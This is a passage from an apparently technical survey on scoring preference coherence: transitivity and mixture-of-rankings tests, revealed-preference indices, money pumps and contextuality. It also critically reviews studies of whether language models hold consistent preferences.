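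The same arithmetic applies to Liu and colleagues' score, but their paper misstates the number of possible patterns for K options as 2ᴷ. For K = 5 that would be 32, fewer than the 120 possible rankings. The correct exponent is the number of pairs, K(K − 1)/2. Random choices produce no cycle in 75% of three-option samples but in only 12% of five-option samples, so scores for different K aren't comparable.

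### Weak stochastic transitivity and mixtures of rankings

A model that answers the same question differently from one run to the next has no single set of choices to count. One solution is to use the majority choice for each pair. In the three-option example, this gives the same scores at q = 0.9 and q = 0.6: one circular triad, a Slater index of 1 and a coefficient of 0.

The formal version of this approach is weak stochastic transitivity. If the model chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it must choose A over C at least half the time. Both circles violate this condition. Amos Tversky made it famous in 1969 with an experiment on gambles.

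Regenwetter and colleagues object that a chooser can violate this condition even if their preferences are transitive on every occasion. They imagine a student, Jim, whose advisor picks a meeting place near wherever she has just been teaching. She teaches in three buildings on three days. The meeting places, from nearest to farthest, are A, B, C from the first building, B, C, A from the second, and C, A, B from the third. Over a term she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Her preferences are transitive each day, because she always wants the shortest walk. The cycle appears only when Jim combines her choices across days, just as majority votes can form a cycle even when every voter has a ranking.

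Their alternative is the mixture of rankings, the test that q = 0.9 fails and q = 0.6 passes. It allows some cycles that weak stochastic transitivity rules out, but it also rules out some patterns that weak stochastic transitivity allows. Suppose another advisor picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, and A over C 70% of the time. These choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. But in a mixture of rankings, A can come below B in at most 10% of the rankings and B below C in at most 10%, so A must come above C in at least 80%, which is more than the 70% observed.

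| Choice probabilities: A over B, B over C, C over A | Weak stochastic transitivity | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 (strong circle) | fails | fails |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 (weak circle) | fails | passes |
| 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 (Jim's advisor) | fails | passes, at the limit |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 (the other advisor) | passes | fails |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 (coin flips) | passes | passes |

The two tests disagree because they assume different reasons for variation in choices. Weak stochastic transitivity suits a chooser who has one ranking and sometimes makes mistakes. The other advisor could easily be such a chooser, with mistakes in 10%, 10% and 30% of choices. The mixture test assumes that the chooser switches between rankings and makes no mistakes. For a language model we seldom know which explanation is right, so it makes sense to run both tests. Even a mixture of rankings with mistakes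 added couldn't explain the strong circle. Mistakes that are equally likely in both directions and happen less than half the time can only pull a probability towards 0.5, so the underlying mixture would need a probability of at least 0.9 for every pair in the circle. In any mixture of rankings, those probabilities average at most 2/3.

The choice of test can affect the result with real data. In his main experiment, Tversky tested eight people, selected from 18 because they seemed prone to cycles. Each compared five gambles in pairs, 20 times per pair. Regenwetter and colleagues found that six of the eight had choice frequencies that no mixture could produce, but the departure was statistically significant for only one.

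They then repeated the experiment with 18 unselected students and three sets of gambles. In 23 of the 54 sets of answers, the frequencies fit a mixture perfectly. Only two departed significantly from one, fewer than the 2.7 false alarms we would expect at the 5% level. But both came from the same student and had p-values below 0.01, so that student may have had circular preferences. The test could detect departures, as it rejected about 77% of simulated choosers whose probabilities lay outside the range.

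Counting circular triads would have given quite different results. Regenwetter and colleagues split each set of answers into 20 rounds and counted the circular triads in all of them. The two sets that departed significantly from a mixture had 29 and 46. Twelve of the other sets had more than 29, including six that fit a mixture perfectly, and one had 55. Since 20 rounds contain 200 groups of three, answering by coin flip would produce 50 circular triads on average.

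In the three-option example, a round with one answer per pair produces a circle with probability q³ + (1 − q)³ if the answers are independent. This is 0.73 for the strong circle and 0.28 for the weak one, compared with 0.25 for coin flips. Even Jim's advisor would produce circles in a third of such rounds, because each answer could come from a different day.

Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that their test forces people to choose even when they are indifferent or have no view. Someone could therefore fail the mixture test because they lack a complete ranking, even if none of their preferences are intransitive. The researchers recommend letting people say they have no preference.

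### Choices from budgets

Economists usually study choices made on a budget, where the options are whatever the chooser can afford. Suppose a model makes two trips to buy rice and beans, with 10 units of money to spend on each. On the first trip, rice costs 2 per kilo and beans cost 1, and the model buys 4 kilos of rice and 2 of beans. On the second trip, the prices are swapped, and it buys 2 kilos of rice and 4 of beans.

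On each trip the model could have bought the other trip's basket for 8, so its first choice reveals a preference for the first basket and its second choice reveals the opposite. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules this out, along with longer chains of the same kind. It requires that if a chain of choices reveals basket A to be at least as good as basket B, then A was not strictly cheaper than B when the model bought B.

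Andrews explains that a theorem by Sydney Afriat makes GARP the counterpart of de Finetti's condition for probabilities. Choices satisfy GARP if and only if some utility function that assigns higher utility to larger amounts explains them all. Passing the test does not identify the function, since many may fit.

Afriat also proposed a score, now called the critical cost efficiency index. We count a basket as affordable only if it costs at most a share e of the budget, and the index is the largest e at which no violation remains. In the shopping example the index is 0.8, because each rejected basket cost 80% of the budget. People often read the remaining 0.2 as the share of the budget that the chooser wasted.

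The money pump index, which Echenique, Lee and Shum introduced in 2011, measures the profit a trader could make from the cycle as a share of what the model spends. The trader would buy each basket at the prices of the trip on which it cost 8, then sell it to the model for the 10 that the model was willing to pay. The trader would spend 16 and collect 20, so the index is 4/20 = 0.2.

The two indices agree here but come apart if we change the second basket slightly:

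| Second basket: rice, beans | Its cost at the first trip's prices | GARP | Afriat's index | Money pump index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg, 4 kg | 8 | fails | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3.2 kg, 3.4 kg | 9.8 | fails | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| 3⅓ kg, 3⅓ kg | 10 | fails | 1 | 0.10 |
| 3.4 kg, 3.3 kg | 10.1 | holds | 1 | 0 |

The third row shows a known defect of Afriat's index, which can equal 1 even when the choices violate GARP. This happens when a rejected basket costs exactly as much as the budget. Andrews proves that a tester can avoid the problem by drawing prices at random from a continuous range, because an exact tie then has probability zero. The proof assumes that the model spends its whole budget and bases each choice only on that trip's prices and income.

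The money pump index is positive whenever GARP fails, but it can change abruptly. Between the last two rows, the basket changes by less than a tenth of a kilo, yet the index falls from 0.10 to 0 because the first trip no longer reveals anything about the second basket. Andrews considers such jumps unattractive in a score for training models. If the data contain more than one cycle, one must also choose whether to report the index for the worst cycle or the average across cycles.

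Afriat's index has a deeper problem that random prices don't solve, which is that it depends on the weakest link in a cycle. In the second row, the model passes up a saving of 2 on one trip and 0.2 on the other, and the index of 0.98 reflects only the smaller amount. Andrews cites Echenique's 2021 critique of how people interpret the index, and regards these limits as inherent in the measure.

Houtman and Maks's count also works for budgets, where dropping one observation removes every comparison that depends on it. The count is 1 in each of the first three rows because dropping either trip removes the inconsistency. It is easy to understand, but it is the same whether the inconsistency wastes a fifth of the budget or a fiftieth.

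None of these scores means much if the budgets make violations unlikely. When one budget can buy everything another can and more, no pair of choices from the two can violate GARP, as long as the model spends all its money. A tester should therefore choose budgets that cross, and compare the model with simulated shoppers who pick affordable baskets at random.

### Testing beliefs and utilities together

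A model might have coherent probabilities and consistent tastes, yet fail to combine them when it makes decisions. Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published a test for this in 2015. The chooser spends a budget on tickets, each of which pays 1 in one state of the world. The chooser passes if a single probability distribution and a single utility function could explain every purchase, where the utility function never values extra money more as wealth grows.

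Suppose that a ticket for rain costs $0.60 and a ticket for dry weather $0.30, and a model spends $3 on four rain tickets and two dry ones. Buying more of the expensive tickets implies a belief that rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather. Later the prices are swapped, and the model spends $30 on 20 rain tickets and 40 dry ones, which implies a belief that dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain. No single belief fits both purchases, but GARP doesn't detect this. The model could not have afforded the second set of tickets the first time, so the two purchases are consistent as preferences over bundles of tickets.

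The general condition is called the strong axiom of revealed subjective expected utility. It applies to any list of comparisons between a larger payoff and a smaller one in which every state and every purchase appears equally often on the larger side and on the smaller side. For any such list, the product of the ticket prices for the larger payoffs can't exceed the product for the smaller ones. In the example, the larger payoffs are the four rain tickets and the 40 dry ones, and the product of their prices is 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36. The product for the smaller payoffs is 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, so the purchases violate the axiom.

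This is because a chooser of this kind buys tickets until each price is proportional to the state's probability times the value of an extra dollar in that state. When we divide one product by the other, the probabilities cancel because the states balance, and the constants of proportionality cancel because the purchases balance. Only the values of an extra dollar remain, and these can't be higher where the payoff is larger.

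Andrews turns this yes-or-no test into a continuous score, E, by ignoring comparisons between payoffs of nearly the same size. A comparison counts only if the larger payoff, multiplied by a number e between 0 and 1, still exceeds the smaller one. E is the largest e at which the axiom holds. In the example, the larger payoffs are twice the smaller ones, so E is 0.5 and the penalty, 1 − E, is also 0.5. If the first purchase had been 3.4 rain tickets and 3.2 dry ones for the same $3, E would have been about 0.94.

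Andrews proves that E equals 1 exactly when the axiom holds, and that at fixed prices it changes continuously with the purchases as long as every payoff is positive. Computing E requires solving a series of linear programs. An earlier index by Echenique and colleagues measures how much we would have to adjust the beliefs or prices to explain the purchases. That index depends only on the order of the payoffs, so it would be the same for the lopsided purchase and the nearly even one. E distinguishes the two, but like Afriat's index, it reflects the mildest comparison in a violation.

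A low score doesn't always indicate a mistake. An umbrella seller may reasonably want more money in dry weather, when business is bad, but the basic test doesn't allow the value of money to depend on the state of the world. The test also rules out ambiguity aversion, the preference for known risks over unknown ones, which some people would welcome in an AI system. Andrews points to weaker tests that allow for each of these.

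### Money pumps and incomplete preferences

A money pump is a series of trades, each of which the chooser prefers to make, that leaves the chooser worse off than before. Suppose the chooser has A and prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B. A trader offers C in exchange for A and a penny, then B for C and a penny, and finally A for B and a penny. The chooser ends up with A again and has lost three pennies.

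For someone to pay their way round a cycle of choices, each preference must be strong enough to outweigh the fee, which a test without prices doesn't measure. Even then, paying isn't always a loss. If Jim's advisor paid a penny to move each meeting to the nearest place, she would get a shorter walk for every penny.

One version of the pump works even on people who plan ahead, despite the common objection that a chooser who foresees the whole series would refuse the first trade. The trader first offers A for a penny. Anyone who declines can then take B, and anyone who declines that can choose freely between C and A. Someone with circular preferences reasons backwards. At the last step they would take C over A, so at the second step they would take B over C. The first offer is therefore a choice between B and A minus a penny, and they pay the penny. They could have had A for nothing by declining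 twice and then choosing it. The remaining way out is to plan to do that and stick to the plan, even though C looks better at the last step.

Incomplete preferences are more disputed. Someone might have no preference between saving a forest and saving a museum, and still have none if the forest had one more tree. An indifferent person would then choose the forest, so this person's preferences are incomplete. Call the original forest A−, the forest with the extra tree A, and the museum B. The person prefers A to A− but has no preference between B and either of them. If they start with A, a trader can offer them B for A, then A− for B. Both trades are permissible, but together they replace A with something worse.

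One reply is that the chooser doesn't have to accept either trade, whereas someone with circular preferences wants to make each one. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who defends incomplete preferences, gave a stronger reply in 2023, which is that the chooser can adopt a policy of never taking an option worse than one they have already turned down. After trading A for B, they would refuse A−. Following this policy never requires them to act against a preference.

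Johan Gustafsson, whose 2022 book Andrews cites on arguments from exploitability, rejects policies of this kind. He holds that a rational choice depends only on the options still available, not on what the chooser turned down earlier. Thornley's policy does block the money pump, and A− is worse than A whether or not Gustafsson's principle is right. But the policy requires a memory of earlier offers. A language model that answers each question in a new session has no such memory, so it can't follow the policy across sessions even if incomplete preferences are rational.

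A tester can look for incomplete preferences by slightly improving an option, from A− to A. If a model picks A over A− every time but splits evenly between B and either of them, the improvement does not affect the comparison with B. These frequencies fail weak stochastic transitivity, because A− ties with B and B ties with A, yet the model never chooses A− over A. They pass the mixture test exactly at its limit, since a chooser who ranks B first half the time and last half the time would produce them. The scores that allow ties, Kułakowski's and Yu and colleagues', count preferences like these as inconsistent, so a tester who uses them implicitly accepts Gustafsson's position.

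## What preference tests have found in language models

Most tests of a language model's preferences make it choose between two options at a time. Some have found very few cycles, while others have found contradictions in a large share of answers. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the scores and options the researchers chose.

### Fitting one utility function to 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. The 500 outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth. Comparing every pair would have taken 124,750 questions, so the researchers used 8,965 pairs, favouring those whose outcomes seemed close in value. They asked about each pair ten times in each order.

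They then fitted a Thurstonian utility model, which assumes that the utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve. The chooser picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment, so

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)).

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of its utility, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the probability of preferring the first is Φ(1) ≈ 0.84.

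Such a chooser always passes the mixture test, because its utilities on each occasion rank all the options. It also satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, because the option with the higher average utility is chosen at least half the time.

The main score is the share of pairs left out of the fitting for which the fitted utilities predict the majority choice. On the three-option cycle, it is 0% for both q = 0.9 and q = 0.6. For example, if we leave out the choice between C and A, the utilities fitted to the other two choices (A over B and B over C) rank A above C, but the model prefers C.

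Mazeika and colleagues report 92.0% for GPT-4o and 50.3% for simulated random answers. Models with higher MMLU scores tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.76. Cycles also became rarer, falling below 1% of sampled triads for the largest models, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. GPT-4o was probably not among them, because the paper gives the logarithm of its cycle rate as −1.61, which is 2.5% if the logarithm is base 10 and higher for the other common bases.

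The researchers also tested whether models value a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires. For example, a 50% chance of $100 should have a utility halfway between those of $100 and nothing. The average error shrank as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.87. The correlation was weaker, at −0.68, when models had to judge the probabilities themselves, as when the lottery was a Democratic win in 2028 and the prizes were the candidates who might achieve it. These correlations don't show whether any model satisfied the rule.

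When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude from all these results that "value systems emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense".

### Few cycles can hide many random choices

Cycles can become less common because a model answers more steadily, even if its preferences are no better ordered. Suppose a chooser has one fixed ranking of three options but picks the wrong option with probability e on every pair. If it answers once per pair, its three answers form a cycle with probability e(1 − e), which is 21% when e is 0.3 and 1% when e is 0.01. The larger models did answer more steadily, so this may explain part of the trend.

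Cycles are also rare when the options differ a lot in value. A hypothetical model might sort the 500 outcomes into ten tiers of 50 and always prefer a higher tier, but settle each pair within a tier by a single coin flip and keep that result. Three options could form a cycle only if they all came from the same tier, so only about 0.24% of triads would be cycles. A utility function could predict the model's choices for about 95% of randomly chosen pairs, which is better than GPT-4o's score. Yet the model would have no ranking of the 50 outcomes within any tier.

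The treatment of close pairs is also open to question. On some pairs, GPT-4o always answered "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B", whichever option came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference and average over both orders. They cite as evidence that the utilities fit better after averaging. But averaging would also improve the fit if the models simply had a position bias, because no utility function over the options can explain a preference for a letter.

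Their other evidence is more convincing. GPT-4o always answered "A" when it had to choose between $3,000 and a car, but it changed its answers when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000. We would expect this from a chooser that valued the car at roughly $3,000.

### Ladders of graded outcomes

*Incoherent Values?* tests finer distinctions with outcomes from the same collection. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each outcome into a ladder of seven steps, from worst to best. One ladder runs from a faint flicker of contentment, through "A human is happy for ten minutes" in the middle, to happiness more intense than anything the person has ever felt.

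GPT-5.5 then checked 146 ladders. The researchers kept the 100 that it sorted into exactly the intended order and that also passed two other checks. One of these tested whether each step changed only the intended property. Only nine of the 146 ladders clearly passed this check and 22 clearly failed. The results for the other 115 were inconclusive, and the researchers did not exclude them on this basis.

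That matters less than it might seem, because the tested models preferred the higher of two steps on the same ladder 97.3% of the time on average. If a model prefers one step to another for any reason, transitivity limits what it can consistently choose when a third option is added.

In the main test, each model compared every step of each ladder with 30 fixed outcomes, answering 20 times per pair. Each combination of ladder and fixed outcome gives a seven-point curve showing how often the model chose each step over the fixed outcome. The main score, strict monotonicity, is the share of a model's 3,000 curves that never fall from one step to the next. It averaged 59.5% across 16 model configurations and ranged from 10.1% to 80.1%.

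### How a dip implies a cycle

A slide presentation of *Incoherent Values?* gives an example from GLM-4.5 Hybrid, a Chinese open-weight model. The model compared steps on the happiness ladder with saving one alligator from death. It chose the human's happiness less often at step 4 than at step 3, and less often at step 7 than at step 6. If it prefers step 4 to step 3, step 3 to saving the alligator, and saving the alligator to step 4, its preferences form a cycle.

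A smaller dip need not produce such a cycle. If a model chooses step 3 over the alligator 95% of the time and step 4 only 90% of the time, it still prefers both steps to the alligator. But the dip may rule out a mixture of rankings. Applied to a ladder, the inequality for mixtures says that

P(lower step over fixed outcome) − P(higher step over fixed outcome) ≤ 1 − P(higher step over lower step).

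If the model always prefers the higher step, the right side is zero, so any true dip breaks the rule. If it prefers the higher step 97% of the time, the rule allows dips of up to three percentage points.

We can score the three-option example the same way, with A as the higher step, B as the lower step and C as the fixed outcome. The curve falls from 0.9 to 0.1 at q = 0.9, and from 0.6 to 0.4 at q = 0.6. Both circles fail strict monotonicity, even though a mixture of rankings can produce the weaker one, at q = 0.6. The mixture test is more lenient in that case because the model prefers the higher step only 60% of the time.

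### Could a coherent model fail?

Strict monotonicity is very hard for a model whose answers vary to satisfy. If a model were indifferent between the fixed outcome and all seven steps, and gave 20 independent answers to each question, only about 0.2% of its curves would pass, because chance alone would make the rest dip somewhere.

Even a chooser with clear preferences would often fail the test by chance. The paper illustrates a passing curve with choice rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90. If these were a chooser's true probabilities, a curve measured from 20 independent answers per step would rise or stay level throughout only about 40% of the time. GPT-5.4 without reasoning scored 41.3%.

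However, the models' answers were not independent. The researchers set the temperature to 0 and report that most choice rates were close to 0 or 1, so sampling noise probably can't explain most of the dips.

A temperature of 0 can make a weak preference look strong. A model that gives one answer a probability of 51% will pick it every time, and a small change in wording can turn 51% into 49%. The curve would then drop from 1 to 0 although the preference had barely changed. The dips may therefore be real contradictions that occur mostly where the model has only a weak preference. The paper defines two checks that would help here, one based on resampling answers and one that counts only statistically significant dips, but it reports no results for either.

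Two less strict statistics suggest that most curves do rise overall. The first is the share of a curve's variation explained by the best-fitting steadily rising or falling line. It averaged 0.93, whereas random scatter would average about 0.5 at most. The second is a significance test for an upward trend, which 77.2% of the curves passed. That figure is probably too high, because the test treats 20 nearly identical answers as 20 separate pieces of evidence.

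The steps also helped to predict held-out choices. The researchers measured the probability that the predictions ranked a case in which the model chose the ladder outcome above one in which it didn't. It averaged 0.918 with the true steps and 0.664 with shuffled ones. The models responded to the steps but didn't keep all seven in order.

Strict monotonicity can also be too lenient, because a flat curve passes. If a model chooses the alligator over every step of the happiness ladder, its curve stays at 0 and so never falls. Opus 4.6 had the highest monotonicity score, but its curves were notably flat, and it had the fewest curves with a significant upward trend. Across the 16 configurations, the monotonicity and upward-trend scores have a correlation of −0.54. A high monotonicity score may therefore result from fixed outcomes that were too easy to choose between, as well as from coherence.

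### Reasoning, size and topic

The researchers ran six models both with and without reasoning:

| Model | Curves that never fall: reasoning off | Reasoning on | Curves with a significant rise: reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
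| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning raised strict monotonicity in five of the six models, with by far the largest gains in the GPT-5.4 family. But in all six models it also reduced the share of curves that rose significantly, so part of the gain may come from flatter curves. The reasoning runs also used a different prompt, which included an instruction to think before answering.

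Larger models were not reliably more coherent. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 in both settings. Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0% and Ministral 3B scored 58.2%, about the same as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. The researchers conjecture that distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, might itself make values more coherent, but comparing three model sizes from one family can't test this.

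The lowest score, 10.1%, belongs to the base version of GLM-4.5, which was trained only to predict text. The researchers take this as support for the view that a base model contains many possible characters and that later training selects among them. The comparison is shaky because they scored this model by the probabilities it gave to its answers, not by the answers themselves. If they used those probabilities directly, a dip too small to change any of 20 answers would count as a failure. The paper's account of this model is also inconsistent. According to an appendix, the model's preferences ran in the wrong direction, but 87.4% of its curves showed a significant upward trend in the trend test.

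Scores varied a lot between topics. Turning reasoning on raised the average from 68% to 89% for life and species, but only from 38% to 39% for personal freedom and from 40% to 43% for religion. The researchers suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data, and they argue that noise would have affected every topic equally.

Noise can cause more dips in some topics than in others, because dips are more likely where a ladder's steps are close in value to the fixed outcomes, and this can easily differ by topic. The topic scores also rest on very few ladders, with four for life and species, three for personal freedom and only one for religion. The religion score therefore reflects how models handled a single ladder and is weak evidence about religious values in general.

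### A study of gambles that found few violations

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, reached a more favourable conclusion about ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. They used five sets of five gambles from experiments on people, including three from Tversky's. A typical choice was between a 7/24 chance of $5.00 and an 8/24 chance of $4.75. They presented every pair in both orders and six formats, and collected 60,000 choices.

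For each model, set and format, they calculated two Bayes factors, which compare how well two explanations predict the same data. One Bayes factor compared a mixture of rankings with an explanation that allowed any choice probabilities, and the other compared weak stochastic transitivity with that same explanation. Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten of them against a mixture of rankings. Llama 3 8B Instruct accounted for seven. Six of the 11 occurred in the format that wrote prizes with a dollar sign and chances as percentages.

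Passing the mixture test is weaker evidence for orderly preferences than it sounds, because a model that chose at random or always picked "Gamble 1" would also pass. Some base models wrote rambling replies such as "I can't choose", so Song and colleagues made every model answer with a single token. This produced usable data, but it also forced an answer from models that may have had no preference.

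All 11 violations came from models with chat or instruction training, and none from base models. This seems to contradict the ladder study, where the base model scored far below its trained version. How the tests are scored could explain the difference. A model that answers almost at random passes the mixture test but nearly always fails strict monotonicity. A trained model gives firmer answers, so its ladder curves have fewer accidental dips, but any cycles are easier to detect.

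The choice of gambles may also have reduced the number of cycles. In one of Tversky's sets, as the paper lists it, one gamble has both a larger prize and a better chance of winning than two others. Any sensible chooser would prefer it to both, which leaves fewer opportunities for a cycle.

### Models as judges

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others. AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, uses such a judge to compare each model's answers with those of a single baseline model. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that the judges' preferences were not transitive and that the resulting rankings depended on the baseline.

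When a judge's preferences are circular, the ranking can depend on which option is the baseline. Suppose a judge prefers chatbot A to B, B to C, and C to A. With C as the baseline, B wins and A loses, so B ranks above A. With A as the baseline, C ranks above B, and with B as the baseline, A ranks above C. The three rankings conflict even though the judge's preferences stay the same.

Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every language model with every other and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results. The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a strength s and sets the probability that A beats B at s_A/(s_A + s_B). This method raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, from 95.0% to 96.4%, and another measure of rank agreement from 82.1% to 86.3%. They also propose a tournament that needs fewer comparisons because it chooses each match based on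 earlier results.

These remedies make the published ranking more reliable but don't make the judge more consistent. When three competitors beat one another in a perfect circle, the Bradley–Terry model gives them all the same strength, so the results no longer show the cycle in the judge's verdicts. A ranking that depends on the baseline also doesn't prove that the judge is intransitive. The judge could rank the answers to each prompt without any cycles and still produce one when we add up its verdicts across prompts, just as Jim's advisor did across days.

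### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Tests that use only forced choices can miss a cycle that appears when we also ask for prices. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often choose a gamble with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second. In a 2026 experiment, four language models also chose one gamble and priced the other higher.

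Suppose a model chooses a 90% chance of $10 over a 10% chance of $80, but prices the first gamble at $7 and the second at $8. If these prices reflect its preferences, it prefers the second gamble to $7.50 and $7.50 to the first gamble. Together with its choice of the first gamble over the second, these preferences form a cycle. Detecting the cycle requires comparing choices with prices. The result fits the earlier finding that models' choices often disagree with their own ratings.

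### Why the results disagree

The main results are hard to compare because random answers would do badly on some tests and well on others:

| Study | Options | Result | What coin flips would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 500 very different outcomes | cycles in under 1% of triads for the largest models | 25% of triads |
| *Incoherent Values?* | seven graded steps against 30 fixed outcomes | 59.5% of curves never fall | about 0.2% of curves |
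| Song and colleagues | five similar gambles | 11 violations in 600 tests | few violations |

The 1% and 59.5% figures differ largely because they use different units. A curve can dip at any of six steps, and a single dip makes the whole curve fail. If dips were independent and equally likely at every step, a 59.5% pass rate would mean a dip at only about 8% of steps.

We can also convert the ladder result into triads. Seven steps contain 21 pairs, and each pair forms a triad with the fixed outcome. Suppose each failing curve has just one reversal, between neighbouring steps, that changes which option the model prefers. Then 40.5% of the curves would each have one cycle among their 21 triads, so about 2% of all triads would be cycles. The true rate would be higher if curves often had several reversals, and lower if many dips didn't change the preferred option. The two studies may still have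 found similar amounts of inconsistency.

The choice of options explains much of what remains. Random pairs from 500 outcomes mostly involve large differences in value, which even the model with ten tiers would handle well, while the ladders concentrate on small differences. *Incoherent Values?* cites an old objection that a utility function fitted to past choices may say little about new ones. The objection is only partly fair to Mazeika and colleagues, who tested their utilities on new pairs and found that random answers failed the test. But those pairs came from the same 500 outcomes, so the result doesn't show that a model's values extend in an orderly way to outcomes slightly better or worse than those it has already ranked.

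The disagreement about scale is harder to settle. Mazeika and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier, ranging from very weak ones to GPT-4o, and the weakest may have had more preference cycles because their answers varied more. Most models in the ladder study are newer and more capable, so a trend that levels off among the most capable models would be hard to see in that study. This difference in models can't fully explain the disagreement, because two small models did about as well as GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

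Counting cycles in the ladder data would give a more direct comparison. Each ladder provides 630 triads of two steps and one fixed outcome, and the researchers already have the answers for all of them. They could report how many triads are cycles, and how many cycles remain after excluding pairs where the model shows almost no preference.

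## Scoring answers to overlapping sets of questions

Betting losses and cycle counts are calculated from one number or one choice per question. But when a model answers several questions in the same context, its answers may also vary together in a way that can't be reconciled across contexts, as with Specker's three boxes. The contextual fraction measures how much of a model's behaviour has this problem.

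### One table for each context

Samson Abramsky and Adam Brandenburger published the general framework in 2011, and Abramsky and colleagues summarise it. The tester lists the questions, their possible answers, and the contexts, which here are the groups of questions asked together in a prompt. The tester then runs each prompt many times and records how often each combination of answers occurs, giving one frequency table per context.

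Suppose we ask a model three yes/no questions, two at a time. In every pair the two answers differ with probability q, and yes and no are equally common. The table for each pair is then:

| | Second answer yes | Second answer no |
|---|---|---|
| First answer yes | (1 − q)/2 | q/2 |
| First answer no | q/2 | (1 − q)/2 |

We now look for a single distribution that reproduces all three tables. It must be a distribution over the eight complete assignments, each of which gives a yes or no to all three questions. If no such distribution exists, the data are contextual. No pair of answers differs in "all yes" or "all no", and exactly two pairs differ in each of the other six assignments. The averaging argument for three options in a circle therefore applies here too and gives the same limit, 3q ≤ 2.

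### The contextual fraction

If no single distribution explains all the data, we can still ask how much of the data one could explain. We give each complete assignment g a weight b(g) and solve this linear program:

maximise the sum of all b(g), where no b(g) is negative and, for every context and every combination of answers, the assignments that give that combination have a total weight no greater than its observed frequency.

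The largest possible sum is the share of the behaviour that a single distribution can account for. The contextual fraction is 1 minus that share, so it lies between 0 and 1.

In the three-question case, every assignment makes at least one pair agree. The observed frequencies of agreement across the three pairs add up to 3(1 − q), so the total weight can't exceed 3(1 − q). If q is at least 2/3, we reach this limit by giving each of the six mixed assignments a weight of (1 − q)/2. The contextual fraction is then 1 − 3(1 − q) = 3q − 2. For q = 0.9, the six weights are 0.05 each and together account for 30% of the behaviour, so the contextual fraction is 0.7. For q = 0.6, it is zero.

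In the unexplained 70%, the two answers always differ, as in Specker's boxes. Abramsky and colleagues prove that no complete assignment ever fits the unexplained part, even if we look only at which combinations of answers occur and ignore how often.

In the three-option example, each comparison is a separate question that appears in only one context, so a circle would count as consistent under the framework alone. To capture the conflict, we add transitivity by allowing only the six rankings as complete assignments. Every ranking goes against at least one of the circle's three choices, and the model's answers go against them with a total frequency of 3(1 − q), so the rankings' total weight can be no more than that. Giving a weight of 1 − q to each of the three rankings that agree with two of the circle's choices reaches this limit, so the fraction is again 3q − 2. The strong circle scores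 0.7, three times its arbitrage profit, and the weak circle scores zero.

### Bell-type inequalities

The condition 3q ≤ 2 is a Bell-type inequality, a limit that holds whenever all the tables come from one distribution. The physicist John Bell derived the first in 1964. The best known is the CHSH inequality, which John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published in 1969.

In a CHSH test, Alice answers one of two questions, a₁ or a₂, and Bob answers b₁ or b₂. Each answer is +1 or −1. If E(a, b) is the average product of their answers to a and b, then the score is

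S = E(a₁, b₁) + E(a₁, b₂) + E(a₂, b₁) − E(a₂, b₂).

*The Bell Experiment, Monadically* (2026) shows why 2 is the limit. If all four answers are each fixed in advance at 1 or −1, the score S equals a₁(b₁ + b₂) + a₂(b₁ − b₂). One bracket is zero and the other is 2 or −2, so S is 2 or −2, and the average score over any mixture of fixed answers lies between −2 and 2. Quantum physics allows scores up to 2√2, or about 2.83, and the arithmetic maximum is 4.

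To compare different inequalities, Abramsky and colleagues divide the amount by which the data exceed an inequality's limit by the largest possible excess. For CHSH this normalised violation is (S − 2)/2. They prove that the largest normalised violation of any Bell-type inequality equals the contextual fraction, and the dual of the linear program finds an inequality that reaches it. For our three questions, the three probabilities of differing can add up to at most 2 in a mixture and 3 in principle, so the normalised violation is (3q − 2)/(3 − 2), which is the contextual fraction we found.

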